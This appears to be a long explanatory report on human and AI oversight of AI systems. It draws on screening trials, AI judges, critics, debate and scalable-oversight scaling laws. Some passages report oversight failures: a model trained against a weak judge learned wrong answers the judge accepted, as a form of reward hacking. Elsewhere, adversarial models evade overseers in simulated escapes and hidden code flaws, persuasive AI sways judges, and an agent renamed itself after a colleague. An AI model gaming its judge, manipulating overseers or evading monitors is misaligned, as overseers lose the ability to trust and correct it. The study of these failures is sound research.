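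The condition treats all errors as equally harmful. The reviewer's 40 corrections would outweigh the 90 false overrides if each corrected error would have done more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false override. That could easily be true of the CT tool, where a missed bleed is usually worse than an unnecessary second look. The case is harder to make for a marking system, where a wrongly lowered grade is about as bad as a wrongly raised one.

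### What happens as the AI improves

When a system is more accurate, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. In the table, the reviewer's habits stay the same and only the system changes.

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | False overrides per 1,000 cases | Accuracy after review | Highest share of right answers the reviewer can override without lowering accuracy |
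|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 40 | 90 | 85% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 95 | 87.5% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 99 | 89.5% | 0.4% |

If a system is right 99% of the time, this reviewer would improve its accuracy only if they overrode fewer than about one in 250 of its right answers. Even someone who fixed every error would lower the system's accuracy if they also overrode 2% of its right answers. In practice, reviewers probably object less often as a system improves, so they override fewer right answers but also correct fewer errors.

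Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments allow a rough estimate of the threshold for real people. Even if the control group had replaced every wrong answer it rejected with a right one, people like these could improve on the chatbot's accuracy only if it was right less than about 62% of the time. For the group with pay and immediate feedback, the threshold was about 84%.

### The evidence up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

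On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). The negative result bears most directly on oversight because it compares an AI system with a human partner to the same system without one. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

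Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They cite an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Compared with accepting all the AI's answers, people's changes led to about 4 fewer right answers per 100 on the hotel reviews and 17 more on the birds. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the arithmetic in the table can't explain the difference, which must have come mainly from what people knew.

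The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI led to losses when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). It led to a small gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but the confidence interval for that gain ran from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two types was statistically significant, although only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks. Oversight consists mostly of decisions, such as whether to accept or override the AI's output, so the loss found in decision tasks is probably the relevant result.

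The results behind these averages vary a lot, and the experiments may not resemble how organisations use AI. They also used AI systems much weaker than current ones. If people's own abilities stay about the same while AI improves, AI alone will outperform people alone on more tasks, and the experiments found losses on tasks of that kind.

### What later evidence adds

The 2024 trial in which GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnoses fits the pattern. GPT-4 scored 92% alone, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, and physicians using it scored 16 points lower.

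The same review found much better results for narrow detection tasks. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that pointed out possible growths raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Doctors can easily check a suggestion by looking at the spot the software marks, and a false alarm usually does little harm.

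These trials compared doctors using AI with doctors working alone, so they show that AI can help doctors, but not that doctors using AI do better than the AI alone. This comparison may be the one a hospital needs if nobody is prepared to let the software work alone.

### One reader or two

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this as repetitive work on hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Lund University notes that radiologists who can do this work are also scarce.

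The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

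Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. If the control group averaged two readings per examination, the AI group averaged about 1.1, so only a little over one examination in ten can have had two readers. An earlier analysis covered the cancers found at screening, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

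| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI than without it. Specificity was the same, so they didn't do this by raising more false alarms. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, they called back 2.2% for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it.

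Cancers that appear between screenings, or within two years of the last one, are called interval cancers. They matter because a programme could find more cancers at screening and still miss the dangerous ones. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance for accepting AI, but it doesn't show that interval cancers became rarer. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48).

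Higher sensitivity alone doesn't show that fewer dangerous cancers were missed, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and it rises whenever radiologists find more. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI led to roughly 74 more cancers being found at screening, but only about 11 fewer being found between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found, and some may never have caused harm.

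*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is optimistic about the additional cancers detected, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some small cancers grow too slowly to harm anyone. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show whether finding these additional cancers helped patients.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group. No group was screened by AI alone, so the trial doesn't show whether radiologists using Transpara did better than Transpara alone. It also doesn't separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of marking suspicious areas. It does show that a hospital can greatly reduce human checking without finding fewer cancers, at least with Transpara.

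MASAI's result also comes from one particular version of the AI, Transpara 1.7. In Norwegian screening data, that version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5%. An update like this would probably help, but it changes which cancers get a second reader.

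### Why dividing the work helps

MASAI's radiologists gave extra attention to the cases most likely to contain cancer. A reviewer who second-guesses every output spends most of their time on correct answers, where any change would be harmful.

Suppose the system refers 200 of its 1,000 cases to the reviewer from the start of the section, and those cases contain 80 of its 100 errors. Among these cases, the reviewer still corrects 40% of the errors and overrides 10% of the right answers.

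| Cases the reviewer sees | Errors corrected | False overrides | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 90 | 85% |
| 200 at random | 8 | 18 | 89% |
| The 200 that the system refers | 32 | 12 | 92% |

The reviewer is no more skilled in the last row than in the others. The system is right on only 60% of the cases it refers to the reviewer, well below the 80% at which this reviewer starts to lower accuracy. It is right on 97.5% of the cases it decides alone, where the reviewer would have made it less accurate.

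Dividing a task between people and AI is a better use of the person than most experiments have tried. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the researchers had divided the task in advance. The average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

The 20 errors among the 800 cases that the system doesn't refer go through unseen, so someone still has to check a random sample of those cases.

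### How much review do two agents need?

*READY or Not* used a clinical audit to measure how much work different AI agents would have to refer to people. An agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gave its confidence as a percentage. Under the proposed policy, a hospital would accept answers above a certain confidence and send the rest to a clinician.

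The researchers ran 16 agents on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose a cut-off for each agent and the other half to check whether the agent and clinician together would be right at least 76% of the time. An agent qualified only if the lower end of the estimate, at 95% confidence, reached 76%.

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases by itself and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, so they look equally good in an ordinary benchmark. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a clinician, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Over 1,000 cases, a clinician would have to read nearly 100 more with GPT-5.4.

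They differ because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The published results imply that Sonnet 5 was right on roughly 84% of the answers the hospital would accept, but on less than half of those it would refer.

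The exact percentage of cases each agent must refer depends on where its confidence cut-offs fall. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a better confidence signal, but it had to refer 61.9% of its cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable cut-off was far stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five different confidence levels, and it qualified only by referring every case.

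A larger weakness is that no clinician reviewed the cases, and the researchers instead assumed clinicians would get 90% of the referred cases right. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if clinicians got only 68% right, but GPT-5.4's would need them to get about 80% right. Referral also saves much less work when the target is high. To reach a target of 85%, every agent had to refer more than 90% of its cases.

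### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who records their own answer before seeing the AI's can't be swayed by it when forming that answer. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, a disagreement is also a useful warning that one of them may be wrong.

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 80%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 26% of cases, which will include 80% of the AI's errors. The AI will still be right in about 69% of the disagreements, so always siding with the person would be a mistake. But if a further check settled 80% of the disagreements correctly, overall accuracy would rise to about 93%.

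*Looks Fine to Me* describes related designs, called cognitive forcing functions, which encourage people to think about a problem before or while they receive help. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that these functions can reduce overreliance on AI. When overreliance falls, people accept fewer wrong outputs, but their accuracy rises only if they don't start rejecting correct ones at a similar rate.

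Breast screening is a test closer to real work. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score was high enough, radiologists discussed the examination even when neither reader had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than the conventional arrangement. Keeping the judgments independent means that people have to do the whole task in every case, and a third reader adds to their work, unlike MASAI's design, which saved labour.

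### Showing uncertainty

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence in each answer, which could help a reviewer decide what to check, made no significant difference on average to how well people and AI did together. Explanations made no significant difference either.

This may be partly because the confidence scores often contain little information. In the clinical audit, the agents' confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 56% and 71% of the time, depending on the agent. Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the confidence scores across the 16 agents, so a buyer can't assume that a more accurate agent's scores are a better guide to its mistakes.

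Ratings from other sources may work better, as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, where physicians saw other models' ratings of ChatGPT's advice alongside other cues. Even a weak signal can be useful for choosing which cases to refer, because the choice doesn't depend on a busy person noticing the signal.

### Planting known errors to test reviewers

An organisation can't tell whether review helps unless it knows how many errors its reviewers correct and how many right answers they override. It can measure both by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

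Planted errors alone measure only k, the share of errors that reviewers correct. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all. To estimate f, the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly override, the organisation also has to include outputs it has already verified as right. The estimate needs to be fairly precise. If reviewers wrongly override 4% of 400 such outputs, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the true rate could be above or below the 4.4% limit in the example.

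The same method could replace the assumption in *READY or Not*. If clinicians were right on 27 of 30 referred cases with known answers, the hospital could be 95% confident that their true success rate was above about 76%. That would be enough for Sonnet 5's policy but not for GPT-5.4's.

Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands Anthropic planted, so this method can expose poor review. Whether it also improves review probably depends on what reviewers learn from the test. One AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article had reminded them to check more. Reviewers don't get that reminder if no one tells them about the errors they missed.

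### Approving plans instead of steps

People reject coding agents' plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they read the plans. There is also some evidence that plans are a good place to look for errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI annotator to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 37 runs, the error entered during task setup or while an agent was deciding what to do. Among the runs where the researchers measured the error's position, the typical error appeared less than a fifth of the way through.

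But most of the errors arose later, after a person would have approved the plan. The AI annotator judged that human review could have caught the error in 31 of the 95 runs, but nobody reran the tasks with a reviewer to test this.

Developers seem to want something between approving every step and checking only the end result. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study of 48 participants in which 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints over confirming everything at the end.

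Hedwig is a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval based on what a developer has approved or refused. In a small test with an invented cautious developer, it asked about all four changes that an AI judge considered worth checking, plus two others. Claude Code, working from written rules, asked about two of the four. With an invented permissive developer, Hedwig asked four times when the judge thought no check was necessary. The test involved only 11 changes and no real developers, so it shows that an agent can adapt the timing of its check-ins, but not that people catch more errors as a result. Such an agent could also learn from careless approvals.

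### Making actions reversible

If people can undo an action, they don't have to catch every mistake beforehand. Wrongly overriding the AI also does less damage when someone can restore its original output.

Undoing an agent's work is harder than restoring its files. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account name back or withdrawn the message.

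The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake. Hardly any of the runs changed a system outside the agent's control, so restoring state may be enough less often for agents that send emails or make payments.

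Undoing and retrying can cause new harm. If an agent makes a payment but the confirmation gets lost, it may pay again. Wang and colleagues report that in one benchmark, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, attaching an idempotency key to every request cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The key is a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The key is less reliable if the agent rewrites the request before retrying, because the new version may get a new key.

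Other designs hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue until a check is complete. This gives a person time to cancel them, but someone still has to notice the problem. In 68 of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven of them.

### Which parts of trustworthy design have measured effects?

Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller's hope that collaboration and trustworthy design can preserve safety has strong support in at least one setting, cancer screening. MASAI measured outcomes for more than 100,000 women, and its main design choice was how to select the cases that should get more human attention. Non-randomised screening studies also support this hope, with 17% to 18% more cancers found, according to the European cancer panel.

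Other measures have more limited support. Cognitive forcing and ratings of individual answers have changed people's decisions in experiments, but those experiments have not shown that they reduce harm at work. Idempotency keys have a measured effect on software, regardless of what the overseer does. Confidence-based referral has good evidence about the agents but relies on an assumption about the reviewers. The evidence for milestone check-ins is mostly about what developers prefer and where agents go wrong.

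Much other advice about oversight still consists of principles. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student answers. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers.

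Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into twelve considerations for designing an overseer's screen. The considerations are sensible, and bored or confused overseers are unlikely to do well. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of the work but didn't test whether the resulting designs help anyone find more errors. A university could test that by giving two groups of markers the same answers on different screens and counting each group's corrections and false overrides.

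## Can AI systems do the overseeing for people?

Markers with 15 seconds per answer could let another AI system read the answers first and pass on only the doubtful ones. Emre Kazim, co-head of the AI governance company Holistic AI, proposes a similar arrangement for AI in general in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). One AI system would continuously monitor another and escalate serious problems, while people would set the rules and thresholds and take responsibility for the consequences of failures.

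People would still have a lot of work to do even if AI systems did the first check. Kazim mentions fraud models that evaluate millions of transactions an hour. If an AI checker at a bank screened a million transactions an hour and referred one in a thousand to a person, and each review took two minutes, the bank would need about 33 people working at all times.

Researchers study a version of this proposal called scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as enabling a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. An AI reviewer judges outputs itself, while an AI critic points out flaws and leaves the verdict to a human. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Many experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge, partly as a stand-in for a person who knows less than the system being supervised.

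### AI reviewers

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that developers adopted AI reviewers because human labelling is slow and costly, and older automatic measures judged meaning poorly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) set out the basic versions, in which a model picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer.

An AI reviewer clearly outperforms the people it replaces on some tasks, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands. It may also do work that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for going through the code. One scientist thought this was the only thing they did better than the human reviewers.

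But an AI reviewer doesn't follow fixed rules as a proof checker does, so someone has to measure how often it is wrong. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested its AI judge on 292 human-labelled attempts to combine conflicting edits to a program. The judge accepted no bad attempts, but it accepted only 64.6% of the good ones. Its approvals were therefore much more reliable than its rejections. On a small separate sample, a variant of the judge accepted two of the four bad attempts.

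Once people know a reviewer's error rates, they can correct its totals. Let h be the share of wrong outputs that it flags, f the share of right outputs that it flags, and e the system's true error rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the reviewer's rates from a small set of outputs with known answers and relies on this relation:

share flagged = f + (h − f) × e

Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. If it flags 12.5% of all outputs, the true error rate is 10%. Correcting the flagged rate in this way doesn't show which outputs are wrong, and many organisations don't do it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most existing methods either treat the reviewer's verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rules of thumb.

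*The RAT* (2026) concluded that large numbers of verdicts from a poor AI reviewer can't replace even a modest amount of human labelling. The study added verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which often passed bad results, to 200 human-labelled examples.

### Critics

Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024) found that model-written critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a weaker judge, using programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, the strong model also defended its solution without a critic.

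The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. In those pairings the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, so it got better at telling them apart.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised its objections instead of checking them. Letting the two sides answer each other had no measurable benefit in any pairing. Five pairings are too few to support a general rule, but a buyer could test both conditions before paying for a critic.

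A human judge can also rely too much on an AI critic. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny feasibility study in which four people rated a scientific paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have made their ratings more alike. When the AI examined its own critique, it found no faults.

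### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Short debates about a reading passage didn't help judges in a 2022 test, but later debates did when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. A 2024 study found that when the debaters had no hidden information, debate didn't consistently produce better answers than the judge gave alone. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

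The best recent evidence about human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 judgments on obscure scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, from people with no special expertise. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers made sure about half of the participants started with a false belief about the subject.

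People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs. But the percentages imply that the debate group had only about 92 people, so its final accuracy isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped human judges. When the AI judges had no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (which could be chance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An organisation that replaced the human judge with a cheap model couldn't assume that debate would still help.

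### When the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled how an overseer's chances fall as the other system gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

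P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating in a game depends on its general ability, which the researchers measured using Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models. Below some level of ability, a model can't really play, so its rating stays flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until the model plays about as well as the game allows. General ability can help one role more than the other. In their debates, more capable models were better judges but not better at fooling judges. When the task was to find hidden flaws in code, ability helped the side hiding the flaws more than the side looking for them.

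A weak overseer might do better through a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step is easier, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, each point of capability adds one point of skill at both overseeing and evading oversight, and overseers have a 400-point advantage. Overseeing the final system in a single step would succeed 9% of the time. Four steps of 200 points would each succeed 76% of the time, so the whole chain would succeed 33% of the time. If neither side had an advantage, a single step would succeed 1% of the time and a chain of two steps only 0.8%. Chains therefore help only where overseeing is easier than evading.

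For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated oversight success rates of 9.4% in a simulated AI escape, 10.0% for hidden flaws in code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate rate is much higher than the others but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

These figures don't predict how often oversight will fail in real use. The researchers instructed the models to play an adversary, and they tested only single steps, then calculated the results for chains. Ordinary mistakes, which nobody is trying to hide, should be easier to catch.

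### When two reviewers share their mistakes

An organisation could have two AI reviewers check the same outputs instead of using a chain. Suppose each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer also misses 90% of the errors the first misses, 9% get past both, so the second reviewer adds little.

Most real pairs probably fall in between. If each reviewer misses a share m of errors and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss a share m² + r × m × (1 − m).

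| Correlation between misses | Errors that get past both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.21 | 29 |
| 0.39 | 45 |
| 0.89 (nine in ten shared) | 90 |

The correlations of 0.21 and 0.39 come from measurements of AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average of 0.21 among ten judges. The correlations were higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 among nine models from seven families. Both studies counted every kind of wrong verdict, so the table only roughly indicates how often two reviewers would miss the same error.

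By a standard formula, k judges with an average correlation of r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent judges. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and at that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together.

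Models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

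Having several models vote doesn't help much. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

Some of the errors that models appear to share aren't really errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the test's answer key was faulty. Kohli's questions included many on which people disagree, so answers that differ from the majority's can also be sensible. Still, several studies using different questions and models have found that models share errors.

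A second AI reviewer may still be worth having. If the two reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.39, adding the second would cut missed errors from 100 in 1,000 to 45, more than four times the 10 an organisation would expect if the errors were independent. Evidence of a different kind, such as a later scan or a restored backup, is more likely to reveal what both reviewers miss.

### Who checks the checker?

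If every AI checker needed another AI to check it, the checking would never end. In practice, it usually ends with people who know the right answers to some cases. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains additional models to predict when each AI judge is reliable, but those models learn from human experts' scores.

Testing a checker doesn't require a huge number of known errors. If a checker catches all 29 known errors in a test, an organisation can be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than about 10% of errors like those. If 1% of outputs are wrong, people would have to check about 2,900 outputs to find 29 natural errors. Planting errors takes less work, but planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

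Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that an AI judge no more capable than the model it evaluates cannot cut the number of human-checked answers needed by more than half, whatever statistical correction is used. This limit applies to an organisation that wants an old model to assess a new one.

Oversight is harder when even experts can't establish the right answer. AI critics and debate are meant to make such work easier to judge, but researchers have mostly tested them on questions with known answers, because otherwise they couldn't score the judges. So people have a reasonable way to check AI overseers on tasks they can check slowly themselves, but not much of one yet on tasks they can't check.

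### When the checker or the system changes

An updated AI checker needs revalidation, like any other changed system. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warned in 2023 that a model's scores are likely to shift when the judge changes, and later comparisons of essay-marking models found such shifts.

Suppose the reviewer that flagged 12.5% of outputs starts flagging 8% after an update. The system's error rate may have fallen from 10% to 4%, or it may still be 10%, with the reviewer now catching 35% of errors instead of 80%. Running the new reviewer on stored outputs with known answers would quickly show which had happened.

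Keeping the checker fixed doesn't solve the problem if the system it checks keeps learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. As training went on, the rewards rose, but the judge's verdicts became less accurate and the model being trained eventually solved fewer problems. It had learned to produce wrong answers that this judge accepted.

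Adding a critic, trained to convince the judge that solutions were wrong, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. It also raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. Accuracy then held up, which may matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The critic improved along with the model because both used the same network. This is good evidence that a weak judge can keep up with a changing system for a while, at least in mathematics.

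### Can a persuasive system mislead its judge?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) gives good reason to worry. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. On questions of British policy, AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. About eight hours of coaching didn't close the gap.

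AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that helps little if a judge's verdict takes effect immediately.

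Unlike judges, though, these people heard only one side, on questions of policy, and had no reward for reaching a correct answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came closer to real judging in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They paid 369 people a bonus for identifying the culprit in a detective story after reading an AI debate. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or extra length. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

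The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, which probably made the effect larger. But training a system to win debates would also select for whatever sways judges. The experiment didn't test whether these tricks would partly cancel out if both sides used them, as they could in a real debate.

Evidence supports some defences. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a complicated point. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics helped only judges who checked what they were told. Carro and colleagues found that combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, whereas letting people discuss the debate added nothing. None of these defences fully protects a judge,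 and a judge who can test a claim directly is much safer than one who has to decide which side sounds right.

### What the people at the top can see and change

An arrangement that uses an AI reviewer, however accurate, counts as human oversight only if the people supervising the reviewer could find out that it was failing and do something about it.

Suppose a hospital uses a second AI model to check every scan that its CT tool has cleared. A safety officer receives a monthly report that the two agreed on 99% of scans. This is human oversight in name only, because the officer can't tell whether the models were both right or both missed the same problems. The officer can complain to the vendor but can't stop the tool from being used.

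Suppose the officer also has radiologists read 200 random scans a month that both systems cleared. If 2% of such scans contained a bleed, a month's sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one. The officer knows how the second model did on scans with known bleeds, can change the threshold at which it refers a scan, and can send all cleared scans back to radiologists. This counts as oversight at the level Gaube and colleagues call systemic, even though no person looks at most patients' scans.

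Without the random scans, people would see only the cases that the second model refers, so they could correct its false alarms but not discover its misses. Kazim dismisses sampled audits as no real oversight of systems that change so fast. An audit comes too late to stop a bad transaction, but without one the bank would have only the second model's own output as evidence that it was stopping any.

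## Who is accountable when no one could check everything?

If the bank's second model lets a fraudulent payment through, nobody at the bank will have looked at it, but the customer will still want an explanation and the money back. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit, which normally requires some control over what happened and some idea of what could go wrong. Legal liability means a court can punish someone or make them pay compensation, sometimes even if they did nothing blameworthy.

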